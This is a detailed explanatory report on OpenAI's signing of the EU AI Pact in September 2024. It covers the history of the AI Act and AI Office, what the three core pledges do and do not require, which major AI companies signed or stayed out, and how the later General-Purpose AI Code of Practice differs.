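# OpenAI and the EU AI Pact: the September 2024 pledges and what followed

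## How the Commission created the AI Pact and approached OpenAI, 2023 to September 2024

On 25 September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, signed the three core commitments of the EU AI Pact. The Pact is a voluntary scheme run by the European Commission, the EU's executive, for companies willing to prepare for the EU's AI Act before its rules bind them. According to the European Commission (2024), signatories promise to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to identify systems likely to be high-risk under the Act, and to promote knowledge of AI among their staff. The Commission states on its page about the Pact that the pledges have no legal force.

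### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans uses at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It had eight such bans in 2024, and a later amendment added a ninth. The second level covers high-risk systems, where a failure or bias could seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Providers of these systems must manage risks for as long as the system is in use, check their data for bias, and write technical documentation before the product goes on sale. The third level carries only transparency duties. For example, chatbot users should know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need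 a label. Everything else is minimal risk.

A company's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in its own work. In its July 2024 explainer, *A Primer on the EU AI Act*, OpenAI placed itself among the providers, who carry most of the duties, and warned customers that they could become providers too. A recruitment agency that buys a CV-sorting tool is a deployer, but it can become a provider if it puts its own trademark on the tool or modifies it in ways the maker did not intend.

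OpenAI's core business falls under a separate set of rules, for general-purpose AI models. These are models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks and that other companies build into their products. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the regulator on request;
- document the model for companies that build on it;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
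- provide a summary of the training material.

The Act presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, pose "systemic risks". Their providers must also evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Pact's pledges cover high-risk systems and transparency, but not these duties.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to arrive in stages. As OpenAI laid out the timetable in its primer, it stood like this in 2024:

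| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The bans |
| August 2025 | Most duties for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for most high-risk systems |
| August 2027 | Duties for older general-purpose models without substantial changes |

Companies that broke the rules would face fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned uses of AI and up to 3% for other violations, according to Portugal Global's *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force*, a copy of the Commission's press release. The law would not bind a company with high-risk products until two years after coming into force, and the Commission intended the Pact for that interval.

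The AI Office, which runs the Pact, is part of the Commission's department for communication networks, content and technology. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024, months before the Act, because the Commission wanted preparations to start at once. The Office's tasks include developing ways to test general-purpose models, collecting complaints about them and investigating possible infringements. The decision also requires it to set up forums with AI developers and encourage codes of practice. OpenAI would therefore deal with the same officials first as partners in a voluntary scheme and later as its supervisors.

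### Breton, Pichai and Altman in May 2023

The Pact is older than the AI Office. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced it on 24 May 2023, after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met several commissioners in Brussels. The AI Act was still a draft, and Parliament and the member states had not begun to negotiate with each other. The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and Courthouse News reported that the chatbot's success had sent officials rushing to add provisions on general-purpose AI. Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*, estimated that the law could take up to three years to apply in full.

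After meeting Pichai, Breton said they had agreed that "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable" and would work with all AI developers on a voluntary pact in the meantime. Google did not immediately answer Liboreiro's request for comment. It was not clear what companies would be agreeing to. Breton told a European Parliament committee that he had in mind the "broad outlines" of the Act, and mentioned labels for AI systems. He wanted "all major" companies in the field to join, European or not.

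Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief, was also looking for a stopgap. She had said the day before that the EU and the United States would work on minimum standards ahead of legislation, according to VOA. After her own meeting with Pichai, she called for "voluntary agreement on universal rules" in a tweet that PYMNTS reproduced.

On the same Wednesday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was much less accommodating during a stop in London on a world tour. He told Reuters that the current draft of the Act "would be over-regulating", though he had heard that legislators would pull it back. He told other reporters that OpenAI would try to comply: "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." He added that there were technical limits to what was possible. The AFP report in the Malay Mail (2023) quotes both his remark about ceasing to operate and Breton's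 reply the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". Breton also told Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained", as Rappler reported. In the same replies, he pointed to the voluntary pact as a way to help companies prepare.

By Friday Altman had retreated, tweeting that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) treated this as a U-turn. "Threat" is slightly strong for what he had said on Wednesday, since the full sentence was conditional and began with a promise to try. But he said it while legislators were still working on the text, and he openly expected them to soften it, so Breton understandably took it as pressure.

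On 30 May 2023, EU officials told Reuters that Breton would meet Altman in San Francisco the following month, partly to get OpenAI into the Pact (*EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June*, The Star). This was within a week of the Commission accusing Altman of blackmail, and sixteen months before OpenAI signed.

### The San Francisco meetings

Just before he left, Breton set out his case more fully in a statement of 18 June, *Artificial intelligence* (Breton, 2023). He wrote that Europe could not "sit back and wait for the new law to become applicable in 2026". The Pact he described was fairly modest. It would bring the main companies together to learn about the principles of the law and the democratic process behind it, and it would follow whatever final text the legislators adopted. He said he was going to see Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta about it.

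The meetings took place on Friday 23 June, and Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI* reports friendly statements from all sides afterwards. Altman said that he agreed with the EU's approach and appreciated its foresight. He told Breton that OpenAI looked forward to "running well in advance and offering a European service in compliance". Breton said that he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on regulation by level of risk and on measures such as watermarking, which puts a hidden or visible mark in AI output so that people can trace it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, went furthest on the Pact itself, saying that Meta supported its objectives but would "need to study the details".

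None of this was a commitment to join. Altman's quoted words are consistent with early compliance but do not mention the Pact. Breton's tweet about their talk, which The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reproduced, mentioned the Pact only in a hashtag. In it, he looked forward to further discussions, "notably on watermarking". The Pact had no text to sign yet either. On the same trip, Breton and Zuckerberg also went through Meta's preparations for the EU's rules on content moderation, disinformation about the war in Ukraine, and the safety of children on Instagram. On the public statements alone, an observer in June 2023 might have guessed that Meta was more likely to sign than OpenAI, but Meta later declined.

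### The call for interest, and Altman's removal

By the autumn, Breton was presenting the Pact as reaffirmed by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. His blog post about her State of the Union letter, *EU leadership in trustworthy AI*, also announced a public assembly for November. At the assembly, held in Madrid on 16 and 17 November 2023, the Commission opened a "call for interest", according to Access Partnership's *European Commission unveils AI Pact* (2023).

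The call, published as the European Commission's *AI Pact*, contains the first substantial description of the scheme. Companies would pledge to work towards compliance and give details of what they were doing or planning. The Commission also called these pledges "declarations of engagement". Companies could start with modest pledges and commit to doing more by a stated date. The Commission would collect and publish the pledges. In return, it offered companies credibility and a "first-mover advantage". It justified the hurry by citing how quickly generative AI had spread in the preceding months.

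In the same week, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Before he returned days later, several politicians cited the dismissal as a reason for regulation. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading the negotiations on the Act, told Reuters that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" and that rules for the most powerful models had to be enforceable. The Dutch minister for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, pointed to the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few influential companies. Both statements are in Fortune's *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023).

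Benifei was objecting to voluntary rules in place of law, not to the Pact. The negotiations had stalled over how far the Act should let companies regulate themselves, and France, Germany and Italy had just backed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for generative models. Breton's position was compatible with Benifei's, because he had never proposed replacing the law with voluntary rules. In June he had argued that the law would not apply soon enough, and in the same statement he had urged Parliament and the member states to adopt it within months.

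Part of the objection still applies. Breton had met Altman in person to persuade OpenAI to join the Pact, and in November OpenAI's board abruptly fired Altman, which showed how suddenly the Commission could lose the person it was dealing with. A pledge that no regulator can enforce lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to. This matters little if binding rules arrive on schedule, but considerably more if they are late.

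### Drafting the pledges

The Commission had planned to gather interested companies in the first half of 2024 but fell behind. On 8 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules* that officials had postponed the June and July workshops on a first draft until the autumn, with no set timeline, because more urgent matters had taken priority.

Two weeks later, on 22 July, the Commission published a draft written by the AI Office. Privacy World's *The EU Commission's Draft AI Pact* (2024) describes core commitments for every participant and separate lists of pledges for organisations that develop AI systems and for those that deploy them. Companies had until 21 August to comment. The AI Office would then prepare a consolidated version for a workshop on 4 September, and the Commission hoped for the first signatories by October.

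By this point the Pact had two parts, which the Commission calls pillars. Pillar I is a network for exchanging experience through workshops and webinars run by the AI Office, and any organisation can join, including universities and charities. Pillar II consists of the pledges, and is for companies that provide or deploy AI. About 550 organisations had answered the call of November 2023, and the figure was some 700 by 1 August 2024, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* (Kroet, 2024). These organisations had expressed interest but had not made any pledges.

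Cisco's head of EU AI policy said the company was "looking into signing up" to the Pact, and his counterpart at IBM thought it a good idea for companies to start putting compliance processes in place. According to Kroet, participants in the September workshop were to discuss a new draft with broader commitments. The Commission says the final version reflects the feedback it received, but its page on the Pact does not list the changes.

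Accounts of the Pact give different dates for its launch because the Commission started it in steps. Breton announced the idea in May 2023. Privacy World's "first launched in November 2023" refers to the call for interest, but the Commission said in that call that the official launch would follow the Act's adoption. In its press release of 1 August 2024, the Commission wrote that it "has launched" the Pact, eight weeks before anyone signed. It has also marked December 2025 as the Pact's first anniversary, although companies signed in September 2024. It probably counts from the publication of the companies' commitments, since it invited signatories to report on their progress on 15 December, twelve months after that publication.

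### OpenAI's primer and Breton's departure

OpenAI published its primer on 30 July 2024, while the draft pledges were open for comment. Its tone was very different from OpenAI's in London. OpenAI wrote that it was committed to complying with the Act, both because the law required it and because the Act's goal matched its own mission, and that it would work closely with the AI Office. It added that regulators still had to settle much of the law's scope, especially for general-purpose models like its own. The original text did not mention the Pact, and OpenAI added a reference to it in an update after signing. But the primer did advise customers to list the AI systems they used, work out each system's risk class, and find out whether they were providers or deployers, which came close to one of the draft core commitments.

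Breton resigned on 16 September 2024, before the companies signed. According to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), he left after a series of tensions with von der Leyen, whom he accused of asking France to withdraw his name for the next Commission. The resignation surprised the technology sector. In *EU tech ecosystem in limbo after Thierry Breton's surprise resignation*, Stieffatre described him as a leading figure of the outgoing Commission because of the AI Act and the EU's two big laws on online platforms, and reported that several industry associations would not comment until they knew who would take over his portfolio.

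The signing took place in Brussels nine days later. Kroet's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* put the number of companies at 100, about one for every seven that had shown interest. Breton had gone to San Francisco to persuade two chief executives to join, but only one of them, Altman, had signed his company up.

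## What OpenAI signed on 25 September 2024

The document OpenAI signed is only three pages long. In it, the EU AI Office (2024) lists three core commitments that every signatory accepts, ten optional ones for organisations that develop AI systems, and seven optional ones for those that deploy them. Companies could sign the core alone and add others later. OpenAI announced that it had signed "the three core commitments" and mentioned no others. The core commitments seem to have changed little during the summer's consultation, since the July draft, as Privacy World summarised it, already contained the same three.

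### The three core commitments

Signatories promise to adopt an AI governance strategy, both to "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" and to work towards compliance with the Act, which itself lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes. The AI Office did not define a governance strategy, so a company could meet the commitment with a detailed plan approved by its board or with a short internal memo. No single article of the Act requires such a strategy, so on paper the commitment goes beyond the law. But any company that meant to comply with the Act would need some plan for doing so, and OpenAI had already declared in July that it meant to comply.

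Signatories also make a more concrete promise to map the AI systems they provide or deploy in areas the Act treats as high-risk. This anticipates Article 6, under which a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product law already subjects to outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and credit.

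The pledge's wording is slightly wider than the European Commission's summary of it. The Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) says signatories have to identify systems "likely to be categorised as high-risk". But the pledge text refers to high-risk *areas*, and not every system in such an area is itself high-risk. For example, software that only schedules job interviews falls under employment, but the Commission's *Employment* guidance exempts it because it has no influence on who gets the job.

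The Act contains no general duty to draw up such a map. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers must assess for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, which is hard to do without a list of those systems. So the commitment brought forward work that OpenAI would have had to do anyway. Signatories did not have to publish the map or change the systems on it.

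On literacy, the pledge and the law are almost the same. Signatories promise to "promote awareness and AI literacy" among their staff and others who handle AI systems for them, with an eye to what those people already know and whom the systems affect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the original Article 4 alongside its later replacement. The original required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of literacy. That is more demanding than promoting it. The legal duty also began to apply on 2 February 2025, little more than four months after the signing. For those four months, OpenAI had promised a weaker version of something the law was about to require. (In 2026 legislators softened Article 4 to a duty to support literacy, which is closer to the pledge.)

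### Best efforts, for a limited time

Signatories agree to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" the commitments, so a company that made a serious attempt to map its high-risk systems would have kept its pledge even if the map had gaps. The words "or contribute to" loosen the pledge further. The AI Office explained that some organisations might be unable to meet a commitment themselves because of their position in the supply chain, and could instead declare an intention to help.

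The mapping commitment carries a further qualifier, "to the extent feasible", which also applies to every optional pledge. The AI Office did not explain who decides what is feasible, so in practice each company does. Some latitude was reasonable because in September 2024 the Commission had not yet issued guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It published its draft only in May 2026, and until then even a diligent company would have had to guess at the difficult cases.

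The pledges are also temporary, running from the day a company submits them until the relevant parts of the Act apply. On that reading, OpenAI's literacy pledge lapsed in February 2025, when Article 4 began to apply. The mapping pledge would have lasted until August 2026 for most systems, but legislators later moved that date to December 2027. The governance pledge has no clear end date because no particular article replaces it.

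The pledges are not legally binding, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. The text provides for no inspections and contains no procedure for complaints or for removing a signatory. The only outside pressure comes from publicity. Signatories agree to let the AI Office publish the commitments they intend to meet, and to report on the results twelve months after publication. The text does not specify what a report should contain or whether the public will see it.

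### The optional commitments

The optional pledges follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems and for transparency much more closely than the core does. They fall into these groups:

| Subject | Pledges for developers | Pledges for deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify foreseeable risks over a system's whole life and work to reduce them | Map the risks to the rights of people the system may affect |
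| Data | Adopt policies for good training, validation and test data | None |
| Logging and instructions | Build in logs that make the system's operation traceable; tell deployers about its proper use and limits | None |
| Human oversight | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems | Take concrete measures for high-risk systems |
| Contact with people | Design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Tell people when they are dealing with AI |
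| AI-generated content | Mark it with watermarks, metadata or similar; give deployers the means to label deepfakes and certain texts | Label deepfakes and certain texts |
| Decisions and work | None | Explain AI-assisted decisions that harm someone's health, safety or rights; inform workers and their representatives about AI in the workplace |

The "certain texts" are those that inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not need a label if a human has reviewed them and someone has editorial responsibility for them.

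More than half of the signatories took on some of these pledges, by the Commission's count. OpenAI gave no reason for taking on only the core ones. It may have thought that the pledges on high-risk systems had little to do with its products, but this would not explain why it did not take on the one on marking AI content. By February 2025, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company was embedding origin metadata in all images from DALL·E 3 and videos from Sora, and had added audio watermarks to an experimental voice model. So it was already doing much of what the pledge required. OpenAI might have been cautious because the pledge covers AI-generated content in general, and it described no comparable mark for text, but this is a guess.

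It is also difficult to check which pledges each company chose. Signatories agreed that the AI Office could publish their choices, but the European Commission's page about the Pact gives only the names of the more than 230 signatories. The Commission's anniversary pages, *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) and *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, give totals and percentages but no breakdown by company. OpenAI's own announcement is therefore the best evidence of what it signed.

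There is no public sign that OpenAI added any Pact pledges later. Its February 2025 update covers the promises it made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, but not the Pact. In July 2025, OpenAI added a long note to its primer on the Act announcing that it would sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, but the note included no new Pact pledges.

### The footnote on general-purpose models

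The most important limit for OpenAI is in the second footnote, where the AI Office says that codes of practice will mostly cover the requirements for general-purpose AI models, and that these "should not be included in the commitments" under the Pact. OpenAI therefore could not have used the Pact to make promises about its models.

This made administrative sense because the Act provided for a separate code on these models, due by May 2025, and two sets of promises about the same duties could easily have conflicted.

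The footnote excludes only the Act's requirements on general-purpose AI models, so OpenAI's commitments could still apply to ChatGPT. The Act distinguishes these models from general-purpose AI systems, which are products that use such a model and can serve many purposes. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models in 2024, is a model in this sense, while ChatGPT is a system.

### An example: a tool that screens CVs

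Suppose a software company in Lyon builds a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and shows recruiters the best five. The tool runs on GPT-4o. The company pays OpenAI for the model and sells the tool to employers under its own name.

This tool is almost certainly high-risk. Annex III includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the Commission's employment guidance gives a very similar product as an example. Recruiters can overrule the ranking, but that doesn't change the classification, because the ranking is still a main input to their decision. The tool would be exempt if it only arranged the contents of CVs in a searchable database.

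The Lyon company is the provider because, under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name is a provider from the start. It therefore has the provider's duties for high-risk systems. The employers who buy the tool are deployers and have their own duties. OpenAI's primer is a little confusing about these roles because it at first describes customers who build GPT-4o into their own applications as deployers.

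The tool would not appear on OpenAI's map, because the mapping commitment covers systems that a signatory provides or deploys, and OpenAI has supplied only the model. But if OpenAI's own recruiters used the tool to hire people in Europe, OpenAI would be a deployer and the tool would belong on its map.

ChatGPT is a harder case, since an employer could paste CVs into it and ask for a ranking. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of such a product, not its supplier, defines its intended purpose. Under the Commission's stricter draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses are part of its intended purpose and the system counts as high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing contradicts it.

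The Commission's argument fits the wording of the Act better, because the Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. But the guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Commission is right, ChatGPT belongs on OpenAI's map unless OpenAI clearly rules out uses such as hiring everywhere it describes the product. If it does, an employer who sets up ChatGPT to rank applicants anyway may itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

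To test its tool properly, the Lyon company also needs to learn from OpenAI what GPT-4o can do and where it tends to fail. The Act requires OpenAI to document its models for companies in this position, but the Pact does not cover that requirement because the footnote excludes duties on models. It also excludes OpenAI's other duties on its models, from the copyright policy to the evaluation of systemic risks. Under a related optional pledge, developers promise to inform deployers about a system's capabilities and limitations. However, that pledge concerns systems rather than models, and it was not among the pledges OpenAI announced.

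### OpenAI's reasons, and whether the pledges mattered

OpenAI explained its decision to sign in two sentences, writing that literacy, adoption and governance were the "right priorities" for spreading the benefits of AI widely and that they fitted its mission. Kroet also quotes Sandro Gianella, who led OpenAI's policy work in Europe and the Middle East, as saying that the company was "proud to support the Pact's core priorities" and that these matched its aim of providing safe and advanced technology for everyone's benefit.

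Both statements are about values, and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave a similar explanation. OpenAI listed "adoption" among the Pact's priorities, which corresponds to the line about fostering the uptake of AI, but it mentioned the mapping of high-risk systems only where it reproduced the commitments themselves. A company that sells AI has an interest in a pledge that encourages other companies to use more of it. The stated reasons may still be sincere, but this interest suggests that signing required little sacrifice from OpenAI.

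Critics doubted the Pact from the beginning. Gao and Li, reporting for DIGITIMES Asia, wrote that its non-binding nature and the absence of key companies had raised concerns about its effectiveness. The core commitments give a further reason for doubt, because a company that made only ordinary preparations for the Act would have kept all three. It is difficult to name anything the Pact required of OpenAI that it would not have done otherwise, except writing a report a year later.

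The Commission would probably accept much of this, since it wanted companies to make their ordinary preparations sooner. On its page about the Pact, it argues that signatories develop a common understanding of the Act, train their staff and assess their own systems in good time. It adds that they can learn from each other and make their safeguards more visible, which should build trust. Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, pointed out in *EU AI Pact* that the commitments are meant to reflect ways of complying with the Act, so he saw some use in them even for companies that had not signed.

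The argument about preparation is convincing for many of the signatories. A bank or a carmaker may use dozens of AI tools from different suppliers without having a full list of them, and a promise to map them could start that work a year or two early. The argument is weaker for OpenAI, which knew its own products and had published advice on classifying AI systems two months before it signed.

The argument about trust depends on what outsiders can see. The AI Office gave signatories the chance to tell the public, in general terms, how they meant to carry out their commitments. *EU targets smooth transition to AI Act with voluntary pact* (Wood, 2024) reports that Nokia used the occasion to describe a governance programme it had set up to strengthen its internal processes. OpenAI's announcement repeated the three commitments almost word for word and described no steps for carrying them out.

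## The AI companies that did not sign, and the Code of Practice of 2025

Stieffatre's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* counts 115 names on the Commission's first list of signatories, while Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* counts 116. The Commission was adding names as pledges came in, which probably explains the difference. Most of these companies do not develop large AI models. The European Commission noted that they came from fields including banking, healthcare and aeronautics, and Gao and Li mention Booking.com, Mastercard and Samsung. But the list also included several of OpenAI's competitors: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, and two smaller developers, Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany.

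The pact's signatories did not include Meta, Apple, TikTok, the French AI company Mistral, or Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Nvidia and Spotify did not sign either, according to ETCentric's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI Join the EU's AI Pact*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch.

Some headlines treated not signing as a refusal, including The Independent's *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*. But only Meta explained why it had not signed. Press coverage of the signing includes no explanation from Apple, Mistral, Anthropic or TikTok, so it is unclear whether they had considered and rejected the pledges or had not got round to them.

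### Meta's explanation and its open letter

Meta gave Euractiv its reason for not signing on 24 September, the day before the ceremony. It said it welcomed harmonised EU rules but was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time", and it did not rule out joining the Pact later. The Independent printed a longer version of the statement, in which Meta added that the EU would miss "this once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation and competition.

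Compliance work is a somewhat weak reason for not signing, since that work would already have covered most of what the Pact required. Meta may not have wanted the publicity or the report due a year later, but it did not say so.

Meta had made a wider complaint six days before the signing, in an open letter it coordinated. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it along with the heads of Spotify, SAP, Ericsson and other European companies. The letter, reproduced in Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024), warned that Europe was becoming less competitive because its regulators' decisions were "fragmented and unpredictable". It said Europeans would therefore miss out on open models, which anyone can download and modify for free, and multimodal models, which work with speech and images as well as text.

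This letter concerned the EU's data protection rules and did not mention the AI Act, so it does not show why Meta stayed out of the Pact. The signers complained that data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about which data companies could use to train models, and they asked for quicker and more consistent decisions. Meta had its own dispute in this area. Earlier that year, it had paused the European launch of its AI assistant after Ireland's data protection regulator intervened over its use of people's data for training.

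Companies could also sign both the letter and the Pact. The chief executives of SAP and Mirakl and the chief technology officer of Criteo signed the letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, and all three companies are on the Commission's list of Pact signatories. Mistral, which TechCrunch described as one of the AI Act's "fiercest critics", did not sign the Pact. Its opposition to the Act may have contributed to its absence, but a company could dislike European regulation and still sign.

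### The Commission's reply

The Commission did not publicly press the companies that had not signed. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it urged all companies to sign but that "they are entitled to make their own decisions" (Bustamante, 2024, *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*). He expected more to sign over time. Morucci (2024), however, wrote in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI* that the absence of such giants did "not bode well" for the effectiveness of European standards.

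Regnier was right about the numbers, as by July 2026 the European Commission listed more than 230 signatories, about twice as many as at the start. Meta, which had left open the possibility of joining nearly two years earlier, was still not among them, and neither were Apple, Mistral, Anthropic or TikTok. The Act binds companies whether or not they signed the Pact, but without these five the Pact fell short of Breton's original aim of bringing in "all major" AI companies.

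### What the Code of Practice covers

The Pact's footnote had left general-purpose models to a separate code. Work on that code began on 30 September 2024, five days after the Pact ceremony, and OpenAI took part. The AI Office had drafted the Pact's pledges itself. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline and just over three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

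The Code has three chapters, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes measure by measure. Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form for each model, with details such as its architecture, its training data and the energy used to train it. It keeps the form up to date for at least ten years and gives the AI Office the information the office asks for. The signatory must also normally give companies that build on the model the information they need within 14 days. The imaginary software company in Lyon would want this kind of information about GPT-4o, but OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply for a model that old.

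The copyright chapter is mostly about how companies collect training data from the web. Signatories promise not to get around paywalls, to stay off sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can tell automated programs to keep out. They must also take technical steps to reduce the chance that a model will reproduce protected works, and give copyright holders a way to complain.

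The chapter on safety and security is by far the most demanding, and applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risks. Each writes a framework that defines tiers of risk and sets out in advance which risks the company will accept. Before releasing a model, the company looks for possible serious harms, tests the model for them, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model, or restrict or withdraw it. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model before release and gives independent evaluators free access for testing. It must report serious incidents quickly, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure.

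Almost none of this overlaps with OpenAI's pledges under the Pact. The closest pledge was the governance strategy, but the Code prescribes the contents of a safety framework, and the AI Office receives the framework unredacted.

The Code also differs from the Pact in legal effect. Both are voluntary, but the Pact's pledges anticipated duties that did not yet bind anyone, while the Code is a way to meet duties that applied from 2 August 2025. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose, so signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following it. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Companies that do not sign have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the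 Commission's *General FAQ*.

*Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) said that companies outside the Code would face more inspections, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation was too strong, since Meta declined, but the Commission had given companies a real incentive to join, which the Pact had lacked.

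### OpenAI's conditional yes

OpenAI was among the first to commit. *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, which OpenAI published within about a week of the Code, announced the company's "intention to sign" if the AI Board formally approved the current version. This condition left OpenAI free to back out if the member states reopened the text. Some reports treated the intention as a signature. Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025), for example, stated on 18 July that OpenAI and Mistral "have signed". The AI Board approved the Code without changes that deterred OpenAI, and the company was on the first official list of signatories on 1 August.

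Much of the announcement covers subjects other than the Code. OpenAI complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe and said it was time to "flip the script". It used the announcement to launch a European programme of data centres, partnerships with governments and funds for start-ups, and asked for simpler rules for smaller companies. Its point, which Meta was about to make in less friendly terms, was that Europe was paying too much attention to rules and too little to building AI.

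As evidence of its safety record, OpenAI cited the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, and its own Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for and limits severe risks from its models. It called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, although governments, not companies, signed it. OpenAI did not mention the AI Pact, which it had signed less than ten months earlier and which was the only one of these schemes run by the EU.

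OpenAI's omission of the Pact from the announcement suggests that the Pact did not matter much to it by then. OpenAI may have left it out because the Code is about models, which the Pact excluded. But OpenAI also wrote at some length about bringing ChatGPT into schools in Estonia and about a policy event in Brussels on "unlocking adoption". It had named literacy and adoption as two of the "right priorities" when it signed the Pact, so it would have been natural to mention the Pact to a European audience here.

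### The other companies decide

Meta refused to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, and this time it objected to the text itself. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also said the Code would hold back the most advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies hoping to build on them.

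In the passages quoted in the press, Kaplan did not say which measures he meant. The Code is more specific than the Act. For instance, the Act's own duties for model providers do not include the 14-day deadline or free access for outside evaluators. But a code that only repeated the law would be useless as guidance, so greater detail doesn't by itself prove overreach. The official finding of adequacy doesn't rule out overreach either, because a code can be sufficient for compliance and still require more than the law does. Meta's position was at least coherent, because if it thought the Code excessive, it could try to satisfy the Act another way and accept closer inspection.

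Anthropic, by contrast, said after reviewing the text that it intended to sign because the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It noted that the required safety frameworks build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had used for almost two years to match its safeguards to the dangers of its models. These reasons explain its support for rules on models, which the Pact did not contain, but not why it stayed out of the Pact.

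Mistral had committed even earlier, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025). This was more surprising, since Mistral and other European companies had recently asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, as The Decoder reported. The Commission had declined their request.

Some other companies were hesitant. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but needed "to read the documents". Google agreed to the whole Code but expressed reservations about copyright and innovation, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. In a statement reproduced in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*,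 the company called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

The European Commission's first list, on 1 August, had about 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). Its list had 28 full signatories in April 2026 but only 21 by September. The Commission does not explain the fall, but none of the large developers left.

### Whether the Pact predicted the Code

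| Company | AI Pact (list of July 2026) | Code of Practice (list of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Aleph Alpha | Signed | Signed in full |
| Anthropic, Mistral | Not on the list | Signed in full |
| xAI | Not on the list | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Meta | Not on the list; did not rule out joining | Refused |
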